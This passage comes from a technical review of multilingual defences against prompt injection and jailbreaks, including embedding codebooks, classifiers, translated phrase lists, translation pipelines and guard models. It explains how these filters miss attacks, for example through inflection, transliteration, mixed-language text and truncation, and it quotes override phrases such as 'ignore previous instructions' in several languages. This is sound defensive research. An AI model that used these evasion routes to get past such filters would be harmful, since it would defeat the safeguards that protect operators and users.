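
They used both systems to translate four English benchmarks into Russian, Chinese and Arabic, giving six translations of each, and tried three multilingual embedding models. The table shows recall, and its range across the six translations, at a false positive rate of about 1% or less.

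| Benchmark | BGE-M3, English | BGE-M3, translated | multilingual-e5-large, translated | jina-embeddings-v3, translated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: same dataset as the codebook | 25.6% | 20.1–22.8% | 4.8–17.0% | 7.0–10.1% |
| 2: templated prompt injections | 91.9% | 78.5–87.7% | 74.8–82.8% | 79.3–91.3% |
| 3: JailbreakBench | 23.0% | 14.0–21.0% | 5.0–10.0% | 6.0–16.0% |
| 4: Aegis 2.0, varied unsafe content | 3.3% | 4.5–6.4% | 1.7–6.4% | 3.9–7.3% |

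Translating prompts into a new language reduces the method's performance much less than a new kind of attack does. With BGE-M3, translation lowers performance on Benchmark 2 by 4 to 13 percentage points, while moving from Benchmark 2 to Benchmark 4 lowers it by almost 90 points, even when the prompts are all in English.

On Benchmark 1, the filter catches only a quarter of the attacks in English, even though they come from the same dataset as the codebook. Some of that dataset's harmless prompts are so close to stored attacks that the threshold has to rise to 0.79 to avoid flagging them, and most of the attacks score below that.

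JailbreakBench has a similar problem. *What Intermediate Layers Know* (2026) notes that many of its harmless prompts are near the boundary of what a model should refuse, such as a request to explain how to dispose of hazardous medical waste. It also has only 100 harmless prompts, so a single false alarm reaches the 1% limit and the recall figures are rough. Aegis covers unsafe content in general, much of which doesn't follow any jailbreak template. A codebook taken from a prompt-injection dataset contains little that resembles such requests.

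These figures are hard to reconcile with *Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks*, which lists low false negative rates among the advantages of an embedding database and describes it as working regardless of language. On three of the four benchmarks, BGE-M3 missed at least 74% of attacks at the strict setting in all three languages. These languages were also easy cases, because each has a great deal of text for training embedding models. The attacks were machine translations, and people who write attacks in Arabic or Chinese may phrase them differently.

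The study reports two different AUCs for some settings. For BGE-M3 on the M2M100 Russian version of Benchmark 2, the AUC is 0.854 in the main results and 0.985 in the comparison of embedding models. For English JailbreakBench, the two figures are 0.618 and 0.719. The higher figure for Benchmark 2 is almost certainly right, because an appendix reports 93.1% recall at a 4.6% false positive rate for that setting. AUC is the area under the ROC curve, which never falls, so this point alone implies an AUC of at least 0.931 × 0.954 ≈ 0.89 and rules out 0.854.

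### What a larger corpus does

A larger corpus produces more false alarms along with more correct matches, as it does with trigram matching. Alanova and colleagues measured the effect by running Benchmark 1 with a quarter, half, three quarters and all of the codebook.

| Share of the codebook | English recall | English false positives | Arabic (M2M100) recall | Arabic (M2M100) false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
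| 25% | 94.8% | 63.2% | 52.0% | 15.6% |
| 50% | 96.4% | 71.0% | 59.5% | 20.3% |
| 75% | 97.1% | 73.7% | 63.1% | 23.1% |
| 100% | 98.1% | 80.1% | 69.9% | 29.0% |

In English, quadrupling the codebook caught another 3.4% of the attacks and flagged another 17% of the harmless prompts. The full codebook caught 98% of the attacks, but it also flagged four out of five harmless prompts, which makes it useless in practice.

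The tradeoff between detection and false positives is much better on templated attacks. A quarter of the codebook caught 82.4% of Benchmark 2's English attacks with 0.7% false positives, and the full codebook caught 94.0% with 1.8%.

The study doesn't show that a small corpus is better, because it doesn't compare recall at the same false positive rate. That would require raising the threshold for each larger codebook until the rate was back at 1%. An operator who adds new attacks to a running filter has to readjust the threshold, or false alarms will gradually increase.

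The study doesn't state the threshold used for these results, but its other tables narrow it to a small range. For the M2M100 Arabic prompts, a threshold of 0.659 gave 71.0% recall, slightly more than the 69.9% here, so the threshold here must have been a little higher. English results on Benchmark 2 put it below 0.666. This range is consistent with 0.66, the single threshold that Alanova and colleagues propose for all languages and describe as roughly a 1% false-positive setting. If that was the threshold, it keeps false positives near 1% on Benchmark 2 but flags 80% of harmless English prompts on Benchmark 1, 55% on Benchmark 3 and 12% on Benchmark 4.

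### Why thresholds differ by language

On Benchmark 1, keeping the false positive rate between 1% and 2% required a threshold of 0.79 for English prompts, 0.74 or 0.75 for Russian and Chinese, and 0.73 or 0.74 for Arabic. The thresholds differ because embeddings keep some trace of the language a text was written in. *LAReQA* (2020), a benchmark for finding answers in a pool of several languages, calls the result same-language bias. Vectors cluster partly by language, so a model may rank an irrelevant text in the question's language above a correct answer in another.

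An Arabic prompt therefore scores lower against an English codebook than its English original would. This applies to harmless prompts as much as to attacks, so the threshold for Arabic has to be lower too. With one threshold for every language, as in the last row of the table above, English speakers get nearly three times as many false alarms, and 30% of Arabic attacks get through, compared with 2% of English ones.

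The bias varies between models. *Making Monolingual Sentence Embeddings Multilingual* found it in LASER and LaBSE, but found no significant bias in its own models. According to *What Drives Cross-lingual Ranking?* (2025), multilingual-E5 is biased toward documents in the query's language almost as strongly as BM25, a ranking formula that matches words. *LANGSAE EDITING* (2026) removes information about language from finished embeddings and reports that same-language texts then crowd search results less, but it did not test this on attacks.

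Translating the codebook to fix this could cause new false alarms. An ordinary Arabic question might score high against attacks translated into Arabic, partly because both are in the same language. The operator would again need a separate threshold for each language and a way to identify each message's language.

Differences between models are larger still. On Benchmark 4, 98% of harmless English prompts scored about 0.80 or more with multilingual-e5-large. With BGE-M3 fewer than 1% reached 0.805. The first model's vectors all point in roughly the same direction, so even unrelated texts look similar, and 0.80 means almost nothing. *Can Embedding Similarity Predict Cross-Lingual Transfer?* (2026) corrects for this crowding with the cosine gap:

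cosine gap = (average similarity of translation pairs) − (average similarity of all pairs).

If an embedding model gives translations an average score of 0.85 and random pairs 0.80, the gap is only 0.05. A model with averages of 0.70 and 0.30 has lower scores, but its gap of 0.40 separates translations from random pairs far better. A threshold chosen for one model is therefore unreliable for another.

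Even for a single model and language, the threshold depends on the harmless text. For English prompts, BGE-M3 required a threshold of 0.68 on Benchmark 2 and 0.81 on Benchmarks 3 and 4. That difference is larger than the one between its English and Arabic thresholds on any one benchmark.

### The claim of 96% fewer successful attacks

Alanova and colleagues also put the filter in front of three language models and counted how many attacks still produced harmful answers. On average the number fell by 96.2% on Benchmark 1, 50.0% on Benchmark 2, 43.7% on Benchmark 3 and 18.6% on Benchmark 4.

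The first figure doesn't fit the filter's recall on the same benchmark. At the strict threshold, the filter catches 20% to 26% of Benchmark 1's attacks, so it should not stop 96% of the successful ones.

The appendix contains the data needed to check this. For each test, it gives the number of attacks that succeeded despite the filter, and that number as a share of the prompts that got past it. Dividing the number by the share gives the total that got past. For Qwen3-4B and M2M100 Russian, 5 attacks succeeded, or 62.5% of those that passed, so 5 / 0.625 = 8 of the 500 prompts passed. Wherever this calculation is possible on Benchmark 1, the result is between 4 and 14. The filter must therefore have blocked more than 97% of the translated attacks, whereas nearly 400 of the 500 would have passed at the strict threshold.

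The two results therefore seem to come from different operating points, with the 96.2% from a much looser one. This is an inference from the tables, since the study doesn't report a false positive rate alongside the reductions. At the looser point, that rate would have to be high, because even the full codebook at about 0.66 flagged 29 to 55% of the harmless prompts while catching only 70 to 91% of Benchmark 1's translated attacks. Alternatively, some of the 500 prompts may also have been in the codebook, which came from the same dataset. A translated copy of a stored prompt would score high regardless of the threshold.

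The same division gives clearer answers for Benchmarks 2 and 3. On Benchmark 3, the number of prompts that got past the filter exactly matches the full-codebook result in all six translations. The 43.7% reduction therefore came with a high false-positive rate, since the filter flagged between 32% and 46% of harmless prompts when it used the full codebook. On Benchmark 2, most of the translated counts roughly fit a threshold of 0.70, where false positives were 0.3% or less. The halving of successful attacks on templated prompts is thus the most useful of the four results, even though it is much smaller than 96.2%.

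The counts call for some caution because, on Benchmark 4, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B have the same counts as each other, both before and after filtering, in five of the seven language versions. Two different models would be very unlikely to match this closely by chance.

### Classifiers on frozen embeddings

As with trigrams, the alternative to a corpus of attacks is to train a classifier on both malicious and harmless prompts, here using their embeddings. The embedding model is frozen, so training changes only the small classifier on top.

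Ayub and Majumdar (2024), in *Embedding-based classifiers can detect prompt injection attacks*, used embeddings to classify 467,057 prompts, of which 23.5% were malicious. They combined three embedding models with three classifiers. The best pairing was OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small with a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, and it reached an AUC of 0.764. They also report precision and recall of about 87%, but those figures can't both describe the detection of malicious prompts. If 23.5% of prompts are malicious, they would imply a false positive rate of about 4% and hence an AUC of at least 0.87 × 0.96 ≈ 0.83, which is higher than the reported 0.764. The figures may be averages over harmless and malicious prompts, in which case the share of attacks caught is probably lower than 87%.

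*Improved Large Language Model Jailbreak Detection via Pretrained Embeddings* (Galinkin and Sablotny, 2024) compared classifiers directly with a similarity search. The training and validation data had 17,085 prompts, 1,580 of them jailbreaks. The search gave each new prompt the label of its nearest neighbour in a database that, unlike a codebook, also stored harmless prompts.

| Detector | Test | False positive rate | Miss rate |
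|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour (NV-Embed) | own data | 3.1% | 12.0% |
| Random forest (Snowflake embeddings) | own data | 0.9% | 21.9% |
| Random forest (Snowflake embeddings) | JailbreakHub | 0.4% | 4.4% |
| Random forest (Snowflake embeddings) | ToxicChat | 0.2% | 81.3% |
| Random forest (NVE5 embeddings) | ToxicChat | 4.6% | 29.7% |

The search caught more jailbreaks than the random forest but raised over three times as many false alarms. Galinkin and Sablotny prefer the random forest, and they are probably right if the false positive rate must stay within 1%, although they didn't compare the two at equal false positive rates.

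They consider JailbreakHub the most realistic of their tests. But they credit it to the same research group, Shen and colleagues, as most of their training data, so the detector's 4.4% miss rate may be low partly because the training data contained similar prompts. On ToxicChat, which comes from a different source, the same detector missed four in five jailbreaks.

Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, measured how much this kind of familiarity inflates scores. He trained classifiers on the internal signals of four language models, using 18 datasets. AUCs were 8.0 to 16.5 points higher when training and test prompts came from the same datasets, as is usual, than when he held out one whole dataset at a time for testing. A classifier could also identify which dataset a prompt came from with 96.6% accuracy, so a detector can score well by learning the style of a source instead of the signs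 of an attack. Sentence embeddings also carry style, so classifiers built on them may have the same weakness.

Qiu and Li (2026), in *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures*, return to comparing distances, but with both kinds of prompt. They first retrain the embedding model to pull prompts with the same label together and push harmful and harmless ones apart. They then group each kind into clusters and keep the centre of each cluster, which they call a prototype. If d_h is the cosine distance (one minus the cosine similarity) from a new prompt to the nearest harmful prototype and d_b the distance to the nearest harmless one, the score is

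1 / (1 + e^((d_h − d_b)/T)),

where T controls how sharply the score changes. Only the difference between the distances matters. A question about prompt injection may lie close to known attacks, but if it lies even closer to other harmless questions its score stays below 0.5.

The retraining raised accuracy by 9.1 to 18.0 percentage points on four benchmarks. The method's AUC was within 0.017 of that of a classifier trained on the same embeddings, and it needed at least 65.9% fewer labelled examples. When Qiu and Li tested both detectors on datasets they had not been trained on, the prototypes were only 1.59 points more accurate on average. The benchmarks differ in format but not in language, so the experiment does not show whether harmless prototypes would reduce false alarms on translated text.

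*Zero-Shot Embedding Drift Detection* (2026) measures the cosine distance between a clean prompt and a version that may contain an injection, and treats a large shift in meaning as a warning. It needs no corpus of attacks when it runs. The method suits applications where the expected content of a text is known, but not a chatbot that receives messages from strangers, because there is no clean version to compare them with.

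### Do malicious prompts share one region of meaning?

Alanova and colleagues base their method on the hypothesis that malicious intent forms a connected region in the space of meanings. They cite both frozen-embedding studies as confirming this, but Ayub and Majumdar found no clear separation between malicious and harmless prompts when they plotted the embeddings in two dimensions.

Plots of this kind are weak evidence because reducing 1,536 coordinates to two discards most of the information. The two main directions in the plot of the OpenAI embeddings account for only 24% of the variation. The classifier results are stronger evidence. Logistic regression, which divides the full space with a single flat boundary, reached an AUC of 0.637, while the random forest, which can pick out many separate regions, reached 0.764. Malicious prompts in that collection seem to occupy many regions with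 harmless prompts in between.

*JBShield* (2025) tested the one-region idea more directly. It compared each new prompt with the average embedding of harmful prompts and the average embedding of harmless ones, treating each kind as having a single centre. This averaged an F1 of 0.62 across five language models and nine types of jailbreak, compared with 0.94 for the paper's own method, which looks for particular concepts in a model's internal signals. *TERM* (2026) plotted the internal signals of a Llama model and also found families of jailbreaks spread over several regions, some of which overlapped with harmless prompts.

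The codebook rule can still work, because it doesn't need attacks to lie in a single region. It flags any prompt within a small distance of one of its 13,811 entries, wherever those entries lie. It needs new attacks to fall near at least one entry and harmless prompts to fall near none. Templated attacks meet the first condition, which is why a quarter of the codebook was nearly enough for Benchmark 2, but the varied content of Benchmark 4 does not.

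The second condition fails, and more data may not fix the problem. *Do Anything Now* found that most jailbreaks in its collection lie close to ordinary role-play prompts, in which someone asks ChatGPT to play a character in a game or story. Many jailbreaks are role-play prompts with a forbidden request inside, so an embedding of the whole text mostly reflects the role-play. *Defending against Jailbreak through Early Exit Generation of Large Language Models* (2024) reports a similar pattern inside a language model. Jailbreaks were closer to plainly harmful prompts than to plainly harmless ones in an early layer, but lay between the two groups in the final layer. That experiment used only 60 prompts of each type.

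Some detectors use a language model's internal representations to compare prompts better. *OMNIGUARD* (2025) searches for the layers where a sentence and its translation are more alike than two random sentences, and trains a harmfulness classifier on the representations from those layers. Jiang and colleagues found that the embeddings of malicious prompts spread apart when the prompts' language changes, so they train their detector to bring them back together.

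Even when translations share an embedding space, that space may not separate harmful from harmless prompts in every language. In *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, Balani and Panda (2026) trained a probe on a language model's internal signals for English prompts and tested it on translations into nine languages. The first test used everyday instructions as the harmless prompts, and the second used XSTest, a set of safe questions with alarming wording, such as words associated with violence.

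| Language | AUC with everyday harmless prompts | AUC with alarming-looking ones |
|---|---|---|
| English | 1.000 | 0.997 |
| Spanish | 1.000 | 0.990 |
| Mandarin | 0.999 | 0.964 |
| Arabic | 1.000 | 0.961 |
| Hindi | 1.000 | 0.931 |
| Telugu | 0.998 | 0.791 |
| Swahili | 0.991 | 0.786 |
| Amharic | 0.977 | 0.561 |

In the second test, the detector was barely better than chance in Amharic, though anyone who ran only the first would conclude that it worked in all of these languages. The last three languages are low-resource, which means that little text is available for training models. Bad translation could explain some of the drop, particularly for Amharic. But the Telugu and Arabic translations were about equally good when Balani and Panda translated them back into English, and the drop was five times as large for Telugu as for Arabic.

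## Phrase lists in many languages and translation before detection

A team with a working English filter can extend it to other languages without training a model, either by translating the filter's phrases or by translating each incoming prompt into English before running the filter. The embedding comparison that Alanova and colleagues tested doesn't need translation because it works on the original text.

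### Translated phrase lists

*Beyond Pattern Matching* and the Python package prompt-shield-ai come from the same developer. The package's documentation, *prompt-shield*, lists 33 input detectors, one of which looks for injections in French, German, Spanish, Portuguese, Italian, Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Arabic and Hindi. A Spanish phrase list is as fast and transparent as an English one. But a list made by translating English phrases will usually include only one of the many ways to word each phrase in the other language.

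Inflection is the most common reason that phrase lists miss malicious prompts in other languages. English "ignore" stays the same whoever the writer is addressing. Spanish has "ignora" for one person addressed informally, "ignore" for one addressed formally, "ignorá" in Argentina, and "ignorad" or "ignoren" for several people. In Russian, the rest of the phrase can change too. "Previous instructions" is "предыдущие инструкции" after "ignore" but "предыдущим инструкциям" after "do not follow". A pattern can cover these forms by storing just the word stems, but the Spanish stem "ignor" also matches "ignorancia" (ignorance).

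Variation in word order adds to the number of strings a phrase list needs. Russian allows the three words of "ignore previous instructions" in any of six orders, though some sound odd. With an informal and a formal verb form, that makes 12 strings for one English phrase. In German, "Ignoriere die vorherigen Anweisungen" becomes "Ich möchte, dass du die vorherigen Anweisungen ignorierst" when the writer starts with "I want you to". The verb changes form and moves to the end of the sentence, while the English phrase stays the same in both sentences.

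Chinese, Japanese and Thai don't put spaces between words. Many English patterns require a word boundary on each side so that "ignore" doesn't match inside a longer word. In Python's regular expressions, there is no word boundary between two Chinese characters, so such a pattern matches "忽略之前的指令" ("ignore previous instructions") on its own but misses it after "请" ("please"). Removing the boundary requirement fixes this, but short entries can then match by accident. For example, "和服" ("kimono") matches inside "产品和服务" ("products and services").

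People also write Russian, Hindi and Arabic in Latin letters, which a pattern in the original script can't match. The Hindi and Nepali test sentences in *Improving Language Identification for Code-Switched Utterances with Integer Linear Programming* (Radoła, Crego and Yvon, 2026) come from social media and are in Latin letters. Spelling varies, so the Russian for "previous" may appear as "predydushchie", "predydushie" or "predyduschie". Oblakov and colleagues note that Russian attacks can combine an instruction override with Latin-letter spelling, and that published tests give limited evidence of how well guard models handle such attacks.

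Some translated phrases also occur in ordinary speech. "J'ignore les instructions précédentes" is French for "I don't know the previous instructions", and it contains the whole command "ignore les instructions précédentes". In Spanish, "ignora" means both "ignore!" and "ignores", so a customer who complains that "el asistente ignora las instrucciones anteriores" sets off the filter. The English complaint wouldn't match because it uses "ignores".

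A native speaker would spot most of these problems, but not every project has one. The developer of *Haris (حارس)*, a detector for Arabic, acknowledges that no native speaker has reviewed any of its 335 Arabic seed examples.

### Why a count of languages says nothing about recall

A filter can be said to support ten languages even if it has only one phrase in each. The prompt-shield-ai documentation gives no recall for any of its ten languages, and its tests are too small to estimate it. In the main benchmark, where multilingual attacks are one of eight categories, the package caught 92.3% of attacks. The documentation describes the test set as 54 attacks and 15 harmless prompts, but the percentages only fit 39 attacks, since 36 out of 39 is 92.3% and no whole number out of 54 gives that figure. If the categories are about equal in size, the benchmark has only about five multilingual attacks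 for all ten languages. Even if the package caught all five, its true recall could be as low as 55%, because a filter with that recall would catch all five about 5% of the time (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05).

Recall also depends on how much of an attack is stock phrasing. In another of its tests, the package caught all 80 attacks that contained an explicit override but only 48 of the 120 without one. Translating the phrase list can't help it catch the other 72.

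Trained detectors can have the same gap between the languages listed and the languages tested. The model card for *Muse Prompt Shield 1 50M* lists injection prompts in French, German, Portuguese, Italian, Spanish and Romanian among the training data, but says that nobody systematically benchmarked performance by language. It also reports that spot checks detected French injections with a confidence of at least 0.999. That figure covers only a few attacks the detector caught, so it doesn't show how many others it would miss.

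An operator can also refuse languages that the filter can't check. Prompt-shield-ai has a detector for this that uses the text's script and the langdetect language-identification library. Refusing a language turns away legitimate users along with attackers, and it works only if the detector identifies the language correctly.

### Translating the prompt

The alternative is to leave the English filter alone and bring the text to it. The program does this in three steps:

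1. Identify the language of the prompt.
2. If it isn't English, translate it into English.
3. Run the English detector on the translation.

An attack has to survive all three steps to set off an alarm. If each step independently preserves 95% of attacks, the share that remains detectable is

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.86.

This calculation assumes that errors at each step are independent, but real errors often overlap because a short or garbled prompt is hard for every step. If all three steps failed on the same attacks, 95% would survive, compared with 85% if no two steps failed on the same one. The result for independent errors is therefore close to the worst case. The success rate at each step matters more than the overlap, and it can be far below 95% for a language with little training text. At 80% per step, only 51% of attacks survive if errors are independent.

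### Identifying the language

Many language identifiers use fastText, a fast text classifier. It cuts each word into short character sequences, looks up a learned vector for each sequence, and adds these to get a vector for the word. It then averages the word vectors. If e is the average and b_l is a learned vector for language l, the probability of that language is

P(l) = exp(b_l · e) / Σ exp(b_k · e),

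where the sum runs over every language k that the identifier knows. In a long sentence, a misleading word has little effect on the average. In a two-word prompt, it can decide the result.

Radoła and colleagues tested GlotLID, a fastText language identifier that covers 1,868 languages according to *CommonLID* (2026). It gave the correct language an average probability of 0.98 on whole sentences and 0.31 on single words. It labelled "i the same lady how u doing" as Norwegian. A smaller identifier, which covers 125 languages, averaged 0.96 on sentences and 0.50 on single words with single words added to its training data.

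Informal writing causes errors too. *DIVERS-Bench* (Ojo, Kamel and Adelani, 2025) tested eight language identifiers on several kinds of text. GlotLID's F1 fell from 93.3% on professionally translated sentences to 71.8% on tweets, even though the tweets covered only eight languages and the translated sentences about 200. The langdetect library scored zero on the group of languages with the least available text in every dataset that included them. An identifier can only choose from the languages on its list, so it mislabels text in any other language, and the translator may then translate from the wrong language.

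Language identifiers do worst on mixed-language text. Ojo and colleagues tested them on sentences that mixed two languages, taking each identifier's two most probable languages. The best result for any pair was 16%, for Basque with Spanish, and most results were close to zero. The identifiers usually found one of the two languages and tended to favour the dominant one, such as English. Favouring English is the worst error for a filter because a prompt labelled English skips translation, so a Russian instruction inside an English sentence would reach the English detector untranslated.

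MaskLID looks for a second language by identifying the main one, removing the words that fit it, and running the language identifier again on the rest. With GlotLID as the identifier, it found exactly the right set of languages for 31% of mixed sentences in Radoła and colleagues' development data. But its accuracy on sentences in a single language was only 69%, against 98% for GlotLID alone. With their own identifier, the figures were 39% and 96%. A simpler precaution is to split the prompt into sentences and translate every one that the identifier doesn't confidently label as English.

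### What translation loses

Upadhayay and Behzadan (2025), in *X-Guard*, built a system with all three steps: a language detector, a translator for 132 languages and a 3-billion-parameter safety classifier that reads English. They tested it on 500 texts written by a language model without safety training and translated into each language. The system labelled 97.2% of the English texts correctly, but only 70.4% across the 132 languages. Every language used the same 500 texts, so the drop must come from language identification and translation, including the translation that produced the test texts.

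Upadhayay and Behzadan traced the low scores in several languages to specific translation failures. Their translator originally covered about 50 languages, and they extended it to the rest using limited text. Its BLEU score, which measures overlap with a reference translation from 0 to 100, was 40 for the original languages and 19 for the new ones. They describe translation as an added point of failure.

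The system did better on prompts that hide a question in one language between questions in others. It translates the questions one at a time. On 100 such prompts, half of them safe, it was right 83% of the time, compared with 62% for Llama Guard 3, a guard model with 8 billion parameters. This test and the larger one used harmful content rather than prompt injections. Accuracy also doesn't separate missed attacks from false alarms.

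Even a perfect translation can get past an exact phrase filter. "Ignora las instrucciones anteriores" becomes "Ignore the previous instructions", which doesn't match "ignore previous instructions" because of the extra "the". Trigram similarity handles this well because "the" adds only four trigrams to the 28 that match, giving a Jaccard score of 28 / 32 ≈ 0.88. Translation therefore works better when followed by a detector that tolerates small changes in wording.

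Like a model that repairs disguised text, a translator built on a general language model may follow the prompt's instruction instead of translating it. It may also refuse to translate harmful text. The filter should treat a refusal as a reason for further checks, because passing the refusal message to the detector would make the prompt look harmless.

### When translation beats a multilingual classifier

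The best comparison of the two approaches comes from toxicity detection, which means finding abusive or hateful text. *Translate, then Detect* (Bell et al., 2025) used ten datasets in 17 languages, all written and labelled by people. It combined several translation systems with English-capable classifiers, and compared the best combination for each language with the best classifier that read the original text.

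Translation had a higher AUC than a classifier trained on a different dataset from the test in 13 of 16 languages. Teams without labelled examples of their own usually have only this kind of classifier. When the classifier was trained on the same dataset as the test, translation had a higher AUC in three of seven languages. The table shows the AUCs for some of the languages.

| Language | Original text, classifier trained on other data | Original text, classifier trained on the same dataset | Translated into English |
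|---|---|---|---|
| Turkish | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Ukrainian | 0.64 | none | 0.85 |
| German | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Russian | 0.81 | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| Spanish | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Arabic | 0.92 | none | 0.89 |
| Telugu | 0.43 | none | 0.49 |
| Malayalam | 0.38 | none | 0.45 |

Four of translation's 13 wins mean little, because both approaches did worse than chance (AUC below 0.5) in those languages, which are Kannada, Malayalam, Tamil and Telugu. Both also did worse than chance in Hindi and Hebrew. Five of these six languages come from a single dataset, so the cause may be its texts or labels rather than the languages. Translation won in nine of the ten languages where at least one approach beat chance, losing only in Arabic.

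The comparison also favours translation slightly, because Bell and colleagues chose the best pipeline for each language by its score on the test data. Translation had more chances of a lucky score because they tried several translators with several classifiers. When they used the same classifier for both approaches, translation still scored higher in 12 of the 16 languages, though they again chose the best translator each time.

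Translation helped more in languages with more web text and better translation quality. It therefore helps least in the languages with the least labelled training data. Amharic is an exception, as it had the least web text in the study but an AUC of 0.99 after translation.

Some translators refused to translate toxic text. Further training on translation examples reduced refusals by Llama 3.1 8B in every language and raised AUC in 11 of 17, mostly languages with plenty of text.

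These results are for toxicity detection and may not carry over to malicious prompts. A phrase like "ignore previous instructions" uses plain words and translates more easily than abuse, which depends on slurs and taboos that often have no English equivalent. But a malicious prompt, unlike an insult, can contain instructions that the translator might follow instead of translating. AUC also doesn't show recall at a 1% false positive rate.

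### Sentra-Guard

*Sentra-Guard* (Hasan, Mehedi and colleagues, 2025) tests translation on malicious prompts themselves. The system translates each prompt into English and gives it to three detectors. One compares the prompt's embedding with those of known harmful and safe prompts, one is a trained classifier, and one is a general language model that judges whether the text implies harmful intent. A weighted sum of their scores determines the result, and people review the uncertain cases.

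The multilingual test covered English, French, Spanish, Arabic and Hindi, with four language models behind the filter. Hasan and colleagues say that detection exceeded 96% throughout, but their table gives 94.3% for Arabic prompts to Mistral 7B. False positives ranged from 0.6% to 2.1%, and the average delay was at most 56 milliseconds.

The detection rate for English is 99.5% with Claude 3 Opus and 96.5% with Mistral 7B. The filter processes the prompt before the model does, so its detection rate shouldn't depend on which model follows. Either the prompts differed between models or the figure measures something other than the filter's recall.

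The headline result is an F1 of 1.00, with 24,144 of 24,145 harmful prompts caught and seven false alarms. Several details make it hard to trust:

- The test data is a collection called HarmBench-28K, for which the paper gives no reference. If it holds the 28,000 prompts its name suggests, the 15% set aside for testing would be 4,200. A count of 24,145 is only possible if the test included training data or the collection is much larger.
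- The paper describes a second dataset as reserved for testing, and elsewhere says that the classifier trained on it.
- On another set of 100 harmful prompts, it reports that 0.007% of attacks succeeded. A single success out of 100 would be 1%.
- The whole system takes 47 milliseconds on average, but its third detector took 385 milliseconds when it ran alone as a baseline.
- The system cuts each prompt to 64 tokens, while the jailbreaks in *Do Anything Now* averaged 555. An instruction at the end of a prompt of that length would never reach the classifier.

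The translation times are also surprisingly short. With the same model behind the filter, French and Arabic prompts took only 2 to 6 milliseconds longer than English ones, while HiveTraceGuard-Pro takes about 14 milliseconds to produce one word. Hasan and colleagues don't name their translator, so nobody can check its speed or quality.

They say the system supports more than 100 languages, but they tested five, all widely spoken. They acknowledge that translation may not preserve an attacker's intent in low-resource or heavily mixed languages. The study therefore can't show how well the method works where translation is most likely to fail and operators most need evidence.

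### Translating requests to an agent

Translation might also help guard models that check an agent's actions give more consistent verdicts. In *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards*, Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026) translated only the user's request in 1,220 recorded agent steps, leaving everything else, including the actions, in English. Any change in a guard's verdict beyond its normal variation must then come from the request's language.

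Beyond the changes caused by altering a few spaces, translation into French changed an average of 1.5% of verdicts among nine guards with fewer than 13 billion parameters, and translation into Amharic changed 4.4%. Some guards blocked more harmless steps, and others missed more attacks. Nemotron Nano 9B had the largest drop in recall, 7.4 percentage points, when the request was in Amharic. The largest commercial guards changed by about one point at most.

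The extra changes tended to occur at steps where the agent's reasoning repeated the original request in English. Demirkiran and Ernstberger suggest that the guards react to the mismatch between the two languages. If so, translating the request into English before the guard reads it should help, but they didn't test this.

### Cost, delay and privacy

In prompt-shield-ai's own benchmark, the package checked 555 prompts per second, while four trained classifiers checked 10 to 15. Language identification is faster still. In *CommonLID*'s timings, GlotLID processed about 3,100 texts per second and another fastText identifier about 13,100.

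Translation is the slow step because a translator has to write out the whole text, while a classifier only produces a label. At 100 tokens per second, a 2,000-token web page would take 20 seconds to translate. Splitting the page and translating the pieces in parallel shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the amount of computing. An agent that reads many foreign-language pages would have to translate each one. Translation is easier to justify for short chat messages, but language identifiers are least accurate on short texts.

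A hosted translation service also receives a copy of every prompt it translates, including any medical details or business secrets. If the application already sends its prompts to the same company's language model, translation adds little exposure. The exposure matters much more for an organisation that runs its own model to keep data in-house.

Such an organisation can run an open translator on its own machines, as Upadhayay and Behzadan's design allows, but the quality may be lower. In Bell and colleagues' tests, the best pipeline for nine of the 17 languages used GPT-4o, which is available only through OpenAI's service. The best pipelines for the other eight used versions of Llama 3.1 8B, which an operator can run locally.

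## Classifiers trained on several languages

A multilingual guard model classifies each prompt in its original language, so it needs no language identifier or translator. Developers build one by training a multilingual base model on labelled examples to label prompts as safe or unsafe.

Most of these guards give their verdict as a word. A template surrounds the prompt with a description of the task and an instruction to answer "safe" or "unsafe". If the model gives the correct word probability p, the loss for that example is

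−log p,

which is 0.1 when p is 0.9 and 2.3 when p is 0.1. Training adjusts the model's parameters to lower the average loss. Developers usually calculate the loss on the verdict alone, so the model learns to judge prompts and not to write more of them.

Labelled prompts are harder to find than base models. Most collections are in English, so developers translate them and keep the original labels. This takes little work, but a bad translation can turn an attack into a harmless prompt that is still labelled "unsafe". Native examples, written by speakers of the language, avoid this problem, but someone has to find and label them in every language.

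### SEALGuard and Southeast Asian languages

*SEALGuard* (Shan, Fu and colleagues, 2025) adapted a 7-billion-parameter chat model built for Southeast Asian languages. Without further training, the model caught only 15.1% of malicious prompts.

They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small correction to them. If W is one of the model's parameter matrices, the adapted matrix is

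W + AB,

where A has h rows and r columns, and B has r rows and h columns. In SEALGuard, h is 3,584 and r is 8. A square matrix of that width has about 12.8 million entries, while A and B together have 2 × 3,584 × 8 = 57,344, or 0.45% as many. Two consumer graphics cards were enough for the training.

The dataset started as 29,604 English prompts, of which 18,846 were harmless, 8,959 plainly harmful and 1,799 jailbreaks. Shan and colleagues used Google Translate to translate them into Chinese, Indonesian, Vietnamese, Thai, Khmer, Lao, Malay, Burmese and Tagalog. They used 5% for training, 5% for validation and 90% for testing, and kept all ten versions of a prompt in the same split. SEALGuard's training set therefore contained only about 1,480 different prompts, each in ten languages.

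The table shows the recall of three existing guards on the test set.

| Guard | Plainly harmful, English | Plainly harmful, nine other languages | Jailbreaks, all ten languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 58.8% | 49.6% | 41.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 45% | 45% | 45% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 59.7% | 29.4% | 21.9% |

Only the language changes between the first two columns, and Llama Guard 3 8B loses 9 points while OpenAI Moderation loses 30. Shan and colleagues also report drops of 18 and 38 points for multilingual jailbreaks, but those figures compare the third column with the first. The prompts in those two columns differ in type as well as language, so the drops can't be attributed to language alone.

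The smallest guard seems unaffected by language only because it was guessing. Its precision was 36%, which is what flagging prompts at random would have achieved, since 36% of the test prompts were malicious.

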